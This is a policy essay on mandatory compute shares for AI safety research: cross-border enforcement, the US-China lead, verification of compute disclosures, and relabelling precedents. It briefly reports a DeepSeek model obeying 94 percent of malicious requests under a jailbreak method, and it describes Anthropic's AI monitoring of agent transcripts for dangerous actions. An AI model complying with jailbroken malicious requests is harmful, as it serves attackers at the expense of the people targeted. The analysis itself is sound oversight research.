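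A country can still lose its nuclear industry if rules make reactors so expensive that companies build fewer of them at home and engineers elsewhere gain the experience. This has largely happened in the United States, though regulation was only one of the causes. Such a decline takes decades, whereas leads in AI last for months.

### Selling models across borders

An AI developer can train a model in one country, run it on servers in another and sell it to customers almost anywhere. A government still has some leverage over foreign developers if it sets requirements they must meet before selling in its market. The European Union's AI Act, for example, covers companies outside the union that put AI systems on its market. A government could also forbid cloud companies on its territory to host models it has not approved.

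That leverage is much weaker for open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machine without dealing with a seller, and nobody can recall the copies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary scheme reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but so far leaves out open ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a compulsory gate that also left out open models would burden American companies and spare some of their main competitors.

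A safety share gives a government even less power over foreign sellers. American officials could test a Chinese model for dangerous behaviour before allowing its sale, much as the FDA judges a foreign drug. But they could not learn from testing the model whether its developer had used 25 percent of its compute for safety. They would need to see the developer's records and data centres, and the Chinese government has little reason to let them. They could ban models from any developer that refused access, but that would keep out safe models along with dangerous ones.

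In practice, a national safety share would probably bind only developers that already operate in the country. In Gan's reference case, a company that raised safety from 5 to 25 percent of its compute by diverting chips from serving customers would have 44 percent fewer chips to serve them. It could then lose sales to a foreign competitor that had no such duty and could offer faster or cheaper service.

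### Moving the chips

Developers could easily avoid a safety requirement by moving work abroad if lawmakers counted only American compute. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips in the United States and uses 50,000 for capability research, 5,000 for safety research and 45,000 for customers. A rule requires 25 percent of its American compute to go to safety research. The developer could comply by reassigning 20,000 chips to safety research. Or it could move 80,000 chips' worth of other work abroad and keep 20,000 chips at home, including the same 5,000 for safety research. Its reported share would rise from 5 to 25 percent without any extra safety research.

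Counting only one subsidiary has the same flaw. Suppose the law requires one third of research compute to go to safety but covers only the company that sells the models. The developer could put all its capability research in a sister company. If the seller kept the 5,000 safety chips and did no other research, it would report a safety share of 100 percent.

Lawmakers could close both gaps by counting all the compute that a corporate group uses anywhere, including chips it rents. A developer would then have to move its legal home as well as its chips to escape the rule. The law could also cover research that staff in the United States direct on foreign servers.

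Moving an entire frontier developer would be difficult. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, leaving about 18 percent for all other countries combined. A developer would need new data centres with enough power, and many of its researchers might refuse to leave.

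These obstacles matter less over time, because most of the chips a developer will use in a few years do not exist yet. Bogaart and colleagues find that the AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. If a developer's total compute grew at that rate and it put every new chip abroad, half its compute would be abroad after nine months.

The American government also has power over developers that leave, because its export controls on advanced chips reach beyond its borders. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how the controls that began in October 2022 drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their will. Officials could refuse to license chips for a foreign data centre whose main purpose was to avoid the safety share. Some chips would get through anyway. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers sent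 $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. But a well-known American company could hardly build its main research centre on smuggled chips, so a rule that counted the whole corporate group would probably keep most frontier work within the government's reach for several years.

### How long is the American lead?

If American developers stay and obey the rule, a foreign rival might still overtake them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo,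 was 177 days behind.

The gap grows each day until another open-weight model appears. It had reached 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Moonshot had already launched the model on 24 October, so by the same method the best Chinese model was only about 53 days behind on that date.

Other tests give longer gaps. Epoch AI put the average gap at four months in the first part of 2026. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model in October was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. UK AISI estimated a cybersecurity gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten in earlier tests. *How far behind are open models?* found gaps of eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six on public ones, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for public questions.

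By Gan's equation, a safety share that cut capability research from 50 to 30 percent of compute would cause a delay of about three months. That would use up all of the lead Raschka estimates if Chinese developers kept their old pace, and about half of the estimated lead in cybersecurity. If the share came from compute used to serve customers instead, it would not reduce the lead. The 15-month delay from Lifland and colleagues' two compute floors would be longer than any of these estimated leads.

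The true American lead is probably longer, because American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Chinese developers can also hold models back, and some now keep their best ones closed. A one-month lead also represents far more progress late in Gan's takeoff period than at the start.

### Would a domestic rule hand China the lead?

"We can’t pause. You can’t, because the Chinese won’t pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, as quoted by the Center for American Progress. LawAI, a research institute that studies AI law, traces the longer version of this argument to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that seemed to show China could match the best American models. People who favour a race conclude that the United States must go faster, because whoever builds advanced AI first will gain enormous power.

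If a safety share let Chinese developers take the lead, the most capable models might also become less safe. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model obeyed 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

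Anthropic competes with these companies and has a commercial interest in restraining them. It argues that a close race makes governments afraid to adopt safety rules, but it does not conclude that America should avoid them. It also argues that tighter chip controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A lead that long would leave plenty of room for a three-month delay.

Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American AI development would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have less to learn from. They learn from American models partly through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. They can also copy American methods or steal the models themselves. Lifland and colleagues put the current American lead at four to eight months but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. The United States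 could speed up again if China came too close. It could also use the time to improve security, since developing better models without protecting them well might only give China better ones to steal.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this reply into a model. The rival's speed is:

speed = a + δG

Here *a* is the progress the rival makes through its own research, G is its distance behind the leader, and δ is the fraction of that distance it closes each month by learning from the leader. When the leader stops, the rival catches up quickly at first. Then G shrinks, the rival has less left to copy, and it depends more on its own research. If the rival had been keeping pace before the stop, and its own research speed stays constant, then:

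catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Here *u* is the value of δG/a when the leader stops, which is the ratio of the progress the rival copies to the progress it makes itself. The table shows the formula's results for leads of three and six months.

| Share of the rival's progress copied from the leader | Catch-up time with a 3-month lead | Catch-up time with a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
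| None | 3 months | 6 months |
| 50 percent | 4.2 months | 8.3 months |
| 80 percent | 6.0 months | 12.1 months |

A six-month lead therefore becomes the year that Lifland and colleagues estimate only if the rival copies about 80 percent of the leader's progress. By the same formula, the rival would have to copy 94 percent with a four-month lead and 58 percent with an eight-month lead. Gan infers these percentages from Lifland and colleagues' estimate rather than measuring them, so the model identifies what the reply assumes but is not evidence that the reply is right. With Raschka's figure of a three-month lead, China would catch up in about six months even if it copied 80 percent.

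Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers copy less. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (roughly, "After two quiet months, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face for Chinese models?"), points out that Moonshot improved its model after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. Moonshot had credited the previous Kimi model's gains to its own designs. But a company accused of copying would be expected to claim this, and Moonshot might have collected answers from American models before the defences improved. The two months without a major Chinese release also came after the new defences, which could mean that distillation had mattered. One model can't settle the question, but it gives some reason to doubt a figure as high as 80 percent.

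### Slowing down without falling behind

A safety share slows American developers but does not stop them, so their position is much stronger than in the table. In Gan's model, a rival that catches up has nothing left to copy, so it can never overtake a leader that advances at least as fast as the rival could through its own research. Under Gan's assumptions, the leader needs to keep only 0.86 percent of its compute in capability research to stay ahead.

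That figure again comes from Lifland and colleagues' estimates, but comparing chips gives another way to check it. The blog Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts America's compute at about ten times China's. Suppose the leading developers' compute differs by the same ratio, their researchers are equally good, and the Chinese company uses half its compute for capability research. Under Gan's square-root relationship, the American company would need to keep 5 percent of its compute in capability research to keep up. A simple 25 percent safety share would leave it with 30 percent, well above the minimum. Lifland and colleagues' two floors would leave at most 5 percent, with no margin for error.

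Chip exports could matter more than the safety share. Astral Codex Ten cites a projection that selling advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage to about twofold. The American company would then need to use 25 percent of its compute for capability research, uncomfortably close to the 30 percent that the safety share would leave. Astral Codex Ten argues that existing safety proposals threaten the lead far less, because they would add only 1 or 2 percent to training costs and reduce a tenfold advantage to 9.8-fold. But that estimate covers rules about disclosure and testing. A safety share that cut capability research from 50 to 30 percent of compute would reduce a tenfold advantage in research compute to sixfold.

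A leader can stay in first place and still see its lead shrink, which leaves it less time to respond to surprises. Speeding up again is easier under a safety share than under many other rules, because a developer can quickly return chips to capability research. But officials would first have to notice that China was close, and a rival might not have released its strongest model.

Details of the rule also affect how much the rival can copy. If the chips for safety work are ones that would otherwise serve customers, American models come out on the same dates as before, so Chinese developers slow down no more than American ones do. Publishing all the code from safety research could reveal methods that make models more capable, so Lifland and colleagues would allow exceptions, such as for code that exposes a model's design. Their nine-month rule for AI research could also let a Chinese company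 use a newly released American model for research months before the model's own developer was allowed to.

Gan finds that some domestic rules can raise the danger worldwide when a foreign rival keeps racing. A ceiling on monthly risk and a nine-month wait both make the American developer safer, but most of the delay they cause comes late in the takeoff period, so the rival can catch up when both countries have very capable models. Minimum compute shares spread the delay over the whole period. The early delay is an advantage against a racing rival, though Lifland and colleagues count it as a weakness of compute shares.

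### Could countries adopt the rule together?

A joint rule would remove much of the fear of falling behind. The United States and China had planned talks on AI after Presidents Trump and Xi met in May 2026, with Bessent leading the American side. However, the Center for American Progress noted a report that the talks would not take place. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using such talks to write shared guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of checking them.

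Judging by Gan's model, the main benefit of an agreement would be extra time. A 12-month pause by both countries, with safety research continuing, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent. If only the leader pauses, the probability is 29 percent, but pausing for more than 12 months would let its rival overtake it. A joint 24-month pause lowers the probability to 7 percent, assuming the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches the end of the takeoff period. If the other country's development remains dangerous until it also reaches that point, the probability with the same pause is 79 percent.

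A pause also becomes harder to protect the longer it lasts, because both countries keep adding chips. In Gan's example, a trailing country that secretly resumed research at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, whose research stays paused. If it resumed two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months, so inspectors would have to detect cheating sooner.

Gan estimates that both countries would gain enough from the agreement to pay for this monitoring for about 19 months. The estimate depends on illustrative values that Gan chose, including how much each country wants to win. If both countries also committed to the same level of safety research and could verify it, as a joint safety share might require, the agreement could last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the original agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it would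 make the agreement unworkable from the first day.

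## Can anyone check that a safety share is spent on safety?

An inspector can see most of what drug and nuclear rules require. A clinical trial has patients and hospital records, and an inspector can check whether a reactor has its backup pumps. A safety share requires a developer to use chips for safety work, but a chip looks the same whatever it is working on. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes computing power as much more dual-use than nuclear material or even the machines that make DNA, which makes agreements about it harder to verify.

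Measuring how much compute a company uses is easier than determining what the compute is for. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) expects frontier companies to track their compute meticulously, because they must control costs and reserve hardware months ahead. It expects the main difficulty to be sorting the uses into categories. Gan cites research showing that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training or running a model. But chip use doesn't show whether a training run is meant to make a model more honest or better at programming, and one run may do both.

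### OpenAI's 20 percent

The best-known promise of a safety share went unchecked. In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* that over four years it would dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than people). It also announced a new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike.

The denominator was therefore fixed. Suppose OpenAI's compute doubled every year and it kept the same number of chips on safety. Those chips would be 20 percent of its compute at the start, 10 percent after one year and 1.25 percent after four. The real amount depends on whether "secured" included chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* describes the pledge as 20 percent of the company's compute budget, a common reading that turns a fixed amount into a share of a growing total.

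OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned. "Sometimes we were struggling for compute," Leike wrote on leaving. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told *Fortune* that its compute never came close to 20 percent and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips (Kahn, 2024). One of them said nobody had told the team how to calculate the figure. The 20 percent could have meant equal amounts each year, or very little until the fourth year.

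That summer, OpenAI wrote to a group of US senators that it was still upholding the commitment, which "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". The 2023 announcement partly supports this, since it said many teams would contribute. But in that announcement OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, while its letter described the purpose as AI safety in general. If the company counted work it already did to keep ordinary products safe, it could meet the target without any new research on superintelligence.

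The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the literal promise by doing most of the work late. The reports are good evidence that the team did not get what it expected, but they don't show how much compute the whole company used for safety. OpenAI has published no accounts that show this either.

### Logging every job

A compute allocation disclosure is a regular, audited report of what fraction of a developer's compute went to each use. Larsen and Dean proposed a detailed version in November 2026. The company would log and classify its jobs, estimate how many chips were idle and publish the totals, and an outside auditor would check them.

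The log would cover all the company's compute, measured in chip-hours. For each research job, it would record the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and data used, and any AI agent that started the job. For customer work, it would record the account, the model and the amount of text. It would also keep the transcript, unless the company had agreed not to retain the customer's data.

The company would then convert different chips into a common unit, such as Nvidia H100 equivalents. Suppose a developer has 100,000 new chips and 50,000 old ones, and each new chip does three times the work of an old one. If 30,000 of the old chips run safety research, safety gets 20 percent of the chips but less than 9 percent of the computing power.

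Next, AI systems and human reviewers would decide which jobs made models even slightly more capable. Larsen and Dean admit that many cases will be unclear, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't label work that greatly advances capability as something else.

Humans could read only a tiny part of such a log. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026. Its monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, of which only about 50 go to human reviewers. That system screens for dangerous actions, not misfiled research, but a compute log would probably also need AI to do most of the sorting. The auditor would therefore have to test the AI classifier as well as individual entries.

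The company would also estimate how much compute was idle, including spare chips, machines under repair and new equipment not yet in use. The table shows the result for Larsen and Dean's invented company.

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer work that also feeds training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Research with minimal capability effects | 4% |
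| Idle | 7% |

More chips sit idle than are used for research with minimal capability effects, so an auditor who accepted the company's word about downtime could miss a lot.

Larsen and Dean suggest publishing these figures every two weeks. Each report would explain the method, estimate the error and list discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the non-capability category, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked.

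The sample could be quite effective at picking up capability work. If such work made up a tenth of the compute in that category, 30 independent draws would include at least one capability project about 96 percent of the time. If it made up 2 percent, the chance would be about 45 percent, but a year of fortnightly reports would almost certainly include one. Someone would still have to recognise the project from a description written by the company.

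A false report also has to carry a penalty. Larsen and Dean would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks required by SB 53, California's 2025 law, and later move them into financial filings or a dedicated regulation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design and disclose their own safety practices but gives government bodies the power to verify what they report. It also concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI, so the state may lack the capacity to check a compute log.

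### An early figure from Anthropic

Anthropic has tried a small version of such a disclosure. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three public measures of AI progress. The company also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams, so that they can monitor such figures.

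Safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Gan's reference case assumes 9 percent. To reach the one third that Bengio and colleagues ask for, Anthropic would need about five and a half times as much safety compute if its total research compute stayed the same. If research took three-quarters of all its compute, safety took between 4 and 5 percent of the total.

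This is one company's estimate for one week, so it may not be typical even of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网, the company also cautions that safety research often needs less compute than training frontier models, so the figure doesn't represent its total safety effort. That is a reasonable objection to judging a developer by compute alone. A large compute requirement could also push safety researchers towards experiments that use many chips, even where a method that uses fewer would teach them more.

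### How wrong could a disclosure be?

According to Lifland, an auditor has to confirm both that the compute it can see went to the uses the company reported and that the company has no other compute. A company could defeat the audit by reporting work under the wrong category or by doing it on compute the auditor can't see.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes a method that would give inspectors raw evidence of how a company used a computing cluster, so that they could check for undeclared jobs. It doesn't cover finding undeclared clusters. A developer might also rent chips or have another company do the work, so the auditor would need to see contracts and payments too.

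Larsen and Dean consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a company that wanted to go faster would have strong reasons to defeat it. They estimate that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even under heavy pressure, but nobody has built such a system. They published the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in any of its details.

Whether a 6 percent error is acceptable depends on the rule. Larsen and Dean discuss a 15 percent cap on capability research, which they roughly estimate would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of runaway AI progress, by a year. If the error is 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that exceeded the cap by the full error would use 21 percent. By Gan's formula for the limit on delay, this would bring any milestone forward by at most 2.9 months, so the cap would still have most of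 its effect.

The same error matters more for a safety floor. A developer that reported using 25 percent for safety might use only 19 percent. In Gan's model, safety researchers would then learn roughly 47 percent faster than with a 5 percent share, instead of 62 percent faster. If the floor were only 5 percent, the six-point error would be larger than the whole requirement.

A company can also mislead auditors without anyone lying. Staff might gradually shift work into whichever category helps the company meet its target, or a group might conceal a project from its own managers. Larsen and Dean still expect a legal duty to help, since a chief executive who must sign the report would want to know it is true.

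The people who use a company's chips can usually explain what they are used for, even though the chips themselves don't reveal it. Lifland and colleagues think that employee interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify how a company allocates compute, if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties. They would still prefer auditors with as much access as a trusted employee. Interviews will become less useful as AI agents start more of the computing jobs, because fewer people will know why each job ran.

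### Publishing the work instead of judging it

Lifland and colleagues instead include a publication requirement in their 25 percent floor, so auditors would not have to judge the purpose of every project. A company could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety organisations.

They expect publication to discourage capability research because the company would pay for all the compute while its competitors shared the benefits. A compulsory floor weakens this deterrent, because the company has to spend the compute on published work anyway and capability research adds no expense. It might choose capability projects that suit its own models or chips better than its rivals'. Publication makes this less profitable and easier to notice, but doesn't remove the incentive.

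It also creates a problem for honest researchers, because the most relevant safety experiments often use a company's newest models and production code, which the company doesn't want competitors to see. Researchers might therefore use older or simpler systems and learn less about the models that matter most. Lifland and colleagues would allow exceptions for sensitive code if they were approved in advance, and researchers could ask auditors for more exceptions. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capability advances were made public.

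The floor would start at about 5 percent of compute, low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it for capability research. Officials could adjust the publication rules until the compute produced useful safety work, then raise the floor to something like 25 percent. A trial like this seems sensible because nobody knows in advance how much secrecy useful safety research needs.

Lifland and colleagues also consider a version without general publication. Auditors would confirm that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models. Officials would then adjust the floor according to that estimate. This would protect more secrets but bring back the difficult judgments that publication was meant to avoid.

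In a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation for a 25 percent tax credit, Haykel also relies on publication. To qualify, a frontier developer would have to publish its findings and spend more on safety and responsible AI than it had the year before. The second condition guards against relabelling, in which a company meets a spending requirement by reclassifying existing work instead of doing more of the required kind. Renaming last year's projects would not count as an increase, as long as officials applied the same definitions to both years.

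That safeguard needs some adjustment for compute. A developer whose compute doubled every six months would have four times as much after a year. It could then cut safety's share from 5 percent to 2 percent and still use 60 percent more compute on safety. A rule meant to maintain effort would therefore have to compare shares as well as amounts.

### Who hires the auditor?

On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the year (quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies also agreed to form internal monitoring teams by the same date and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. By then, they would also aim to have independent board committees review whether they were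 keeping to the accord they signed in September.

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that these commitments are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. None of the commitments sets a minimum share of compute for safety. An auditor hired to look for unexpected model behaviour may have no reason to examine the company's chip-hours. Still, if the auditors gain regular access to internal systems, a later law could extend their task to compute.

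The agreement also leaves each company to hire its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on the danger of this arrangement. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In that group, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent and the factories polluted less.

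An AI audit is harder to repeat than a chimney test because it depends partly on judgment. But a second team could classify a random sample of jobs without seeing the first team's answers. A regulator could also choose the auditors and pay them from a levy on all frontier developers.

### Companies that already have to spend a share

Governments have imposed spending shares on other industries, and economists have studied how companies responded. These rules are more like a safety share than drug approval or reactor licensing is, because they also govern how a company uses its money.

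In China, a company that spends a large enough share of its sales revenue on research can qualify for a profit tax rate of 15 percent instead of 25 percent. From 2008 the minimum share was 6 percent for small companies, 4 percent for medium ones and 3 percent for large ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) used tax records to study the scheme in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*.

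Suppose a large company has sales of 1 billion yuan, profits of 100 million and research spending of 25 million. It needs another 5 million yuan of research to reach 3 percent of sales, and the lower tax rate would save it about 10 million. The company could do the extra research and still gain money overall. Or it could move 5 million yuan of ordinary office costs into its research accounts and keep the whole tax saving.

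Companies both spent money on real research and relabelled other expenses as research. Unusually large numbers reported research spending just above the minimum for their size. Chinese accounts include research in administrative expenses, and other administrative expenses dropped abruptly at the same thresholds, which suggests that companies reclassified some of them. Chen, Liu and colleagues estimate that relabelling made up 24.2 percent of reported research. The rest was real, and they find that doubling real research raised a company's productivity by 9 percent.

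The split between real and relabelled spending comes from a model of how companies behave, so it is less certain than the bunching, which appears directly in the data. The paper's simulations also suggest that a threshold can work better than an ordinary tax credit when relabelling is common. This somewhat favours a fixed share over a credit like Haykel's, although that proposal has its own protection against relabelling.

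Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act has required American health insurers to spend at least 80 percent of premiums from individuals and small groups, and 85 percent from large groups, on medical claims and improvements in care. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference to its customers. *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2019) compared insurers that had been below the minimum with those already above it.

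Lawmakers hoped that the rule would reduce premiums, but an insurer can also comply by letting claims rise. Suppose it collects $100 in premiums and pays $72 in claims. It could cut premiums to $90, which would leave $18 for costs and profit, or let claims rise to $80, which would leave $20. Cicala and colleagues found that claims rose almost one for one with an insurer's distance below the minimum. The increase averaged 7 percent in the individual market and 2 percent in the group market, and premiums did not fall.

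The insurers did spend the money on medical claims rather than just relabel their expenses. But claims may have risen because patients received more care, or because insurers bargained less hard and paid more for the same care. The law set the share that insurers had to spend but did not measure what patients got for it.

India's Companies Act of 2013 requires some companies to spend at least 2 percent of their average net profit over the previous three years on social causes such as education, health or the environment. The rule covers companies with a net worth of at least 5 billion rupees, sales of at least 10 billion or a net profit of at least 50 million. At first, a company that missed the target only had to explain why.

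*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2018) compared companies covered by the rule with companies that were not, before and after it took effect. Total social spending by the covered companies rose significantly despite the weak penalty. Companies that had spent less than 2 percent increased their contributions, but large companies that had spent more than 2 percent cut theirs. These large companies probably cut back because generous spending made them stand out less once the law required every large company to contribute.

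### What might happen at 25 percent

The simplest prediction is that AI developers would report just over the minimum. If the law required a 25 percent safety share, few would volunteer 35 percent, since they could use the extra chips to serve customers or improve the next model. A developer could also treat the legal minimum as proof that it was doing enough. The choice of percentage therefore matters more than it would under an approval gate, where a company may improve its chance of approval by spending more on evidence.

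A low minimum could even reduce the total number of chips used for safety. Suppose one developer has 100,000 chips and uses 2 percent for safety, while a smaller, more cautious one has 10,000 and uses 40 percent. If both moved to a new 5 percent minimum, the larger developer would add 3,000 safety chips and the smaller one would remove 3,500. Nobody knows whether a cautious developer would cut back that far, because its staff and investors might object. A law could reduce the danger by requiring any developer that lowers its share to give a public reason.

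Relabelling would probably be a bigger problem under a compulsory AI rule than in China. If 24.2 percent of the reported safety compute were relabelled, a developer reporting 25 percent would really use about 19 percent, still nearly four times the share in Gan's reference case. But the Chinese companies that bunched at the threshold usually had a fairly small gap to close, and those far below it could ignore the tax break. A developer at 5 percent would have to move another 20 percent of its compute to safety. The line between safety and capability research is also less clear than the line between research and office expenses.

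Economists could detect the relabelling in China because they had records from thousands of companies and could see another category shrink at the threshold. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so no such pattern would stand out. An auditor could look for relabelling within one company by checking whether jobs with the same owners, code and data moved from capability to safety when the rule took effect. The auditor would need a reliable log from before the rule, which is a good reason to begin disclosures early.

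The insurance results suggest that developers would also do more real safety work, though they might not do it efficiently. Insurers pay most of the required money to outside doctors and hospitals, whose bills an inspector can check, but safety research happens mostly inside the company that has to comply. Even if the company published its research, outsiders would learn only what it had done and would still have to judge whether it was worth doing.

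A rule based on research compute alone leaves another way to comply without extra safety work. In Gan's reference case, the developer could keep safety at 5 percent of all compute and still meet a one-third requirement by cutting capability research from 50 to 10 percent and using the other 40 points to serve customers. This would greatly slow its progress, so no developer would choose it freely. But a developer that mislabeled capability research as serving customers could report the same ratio without slowing down, so auditors would also have to check the categories outside the safety share.

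None of the three precedents involves measuring anything like the reduction in danger that a safety share is meant to produce. Chen, Liu and colleagues could check whether research made companies more productive, and a health economist can count treatments or deaths. AI has no agreed measure of how much safer a year of research has made future models. A government could therefore confirm that developers had spent more on safety and still not know whether the spending had worked.
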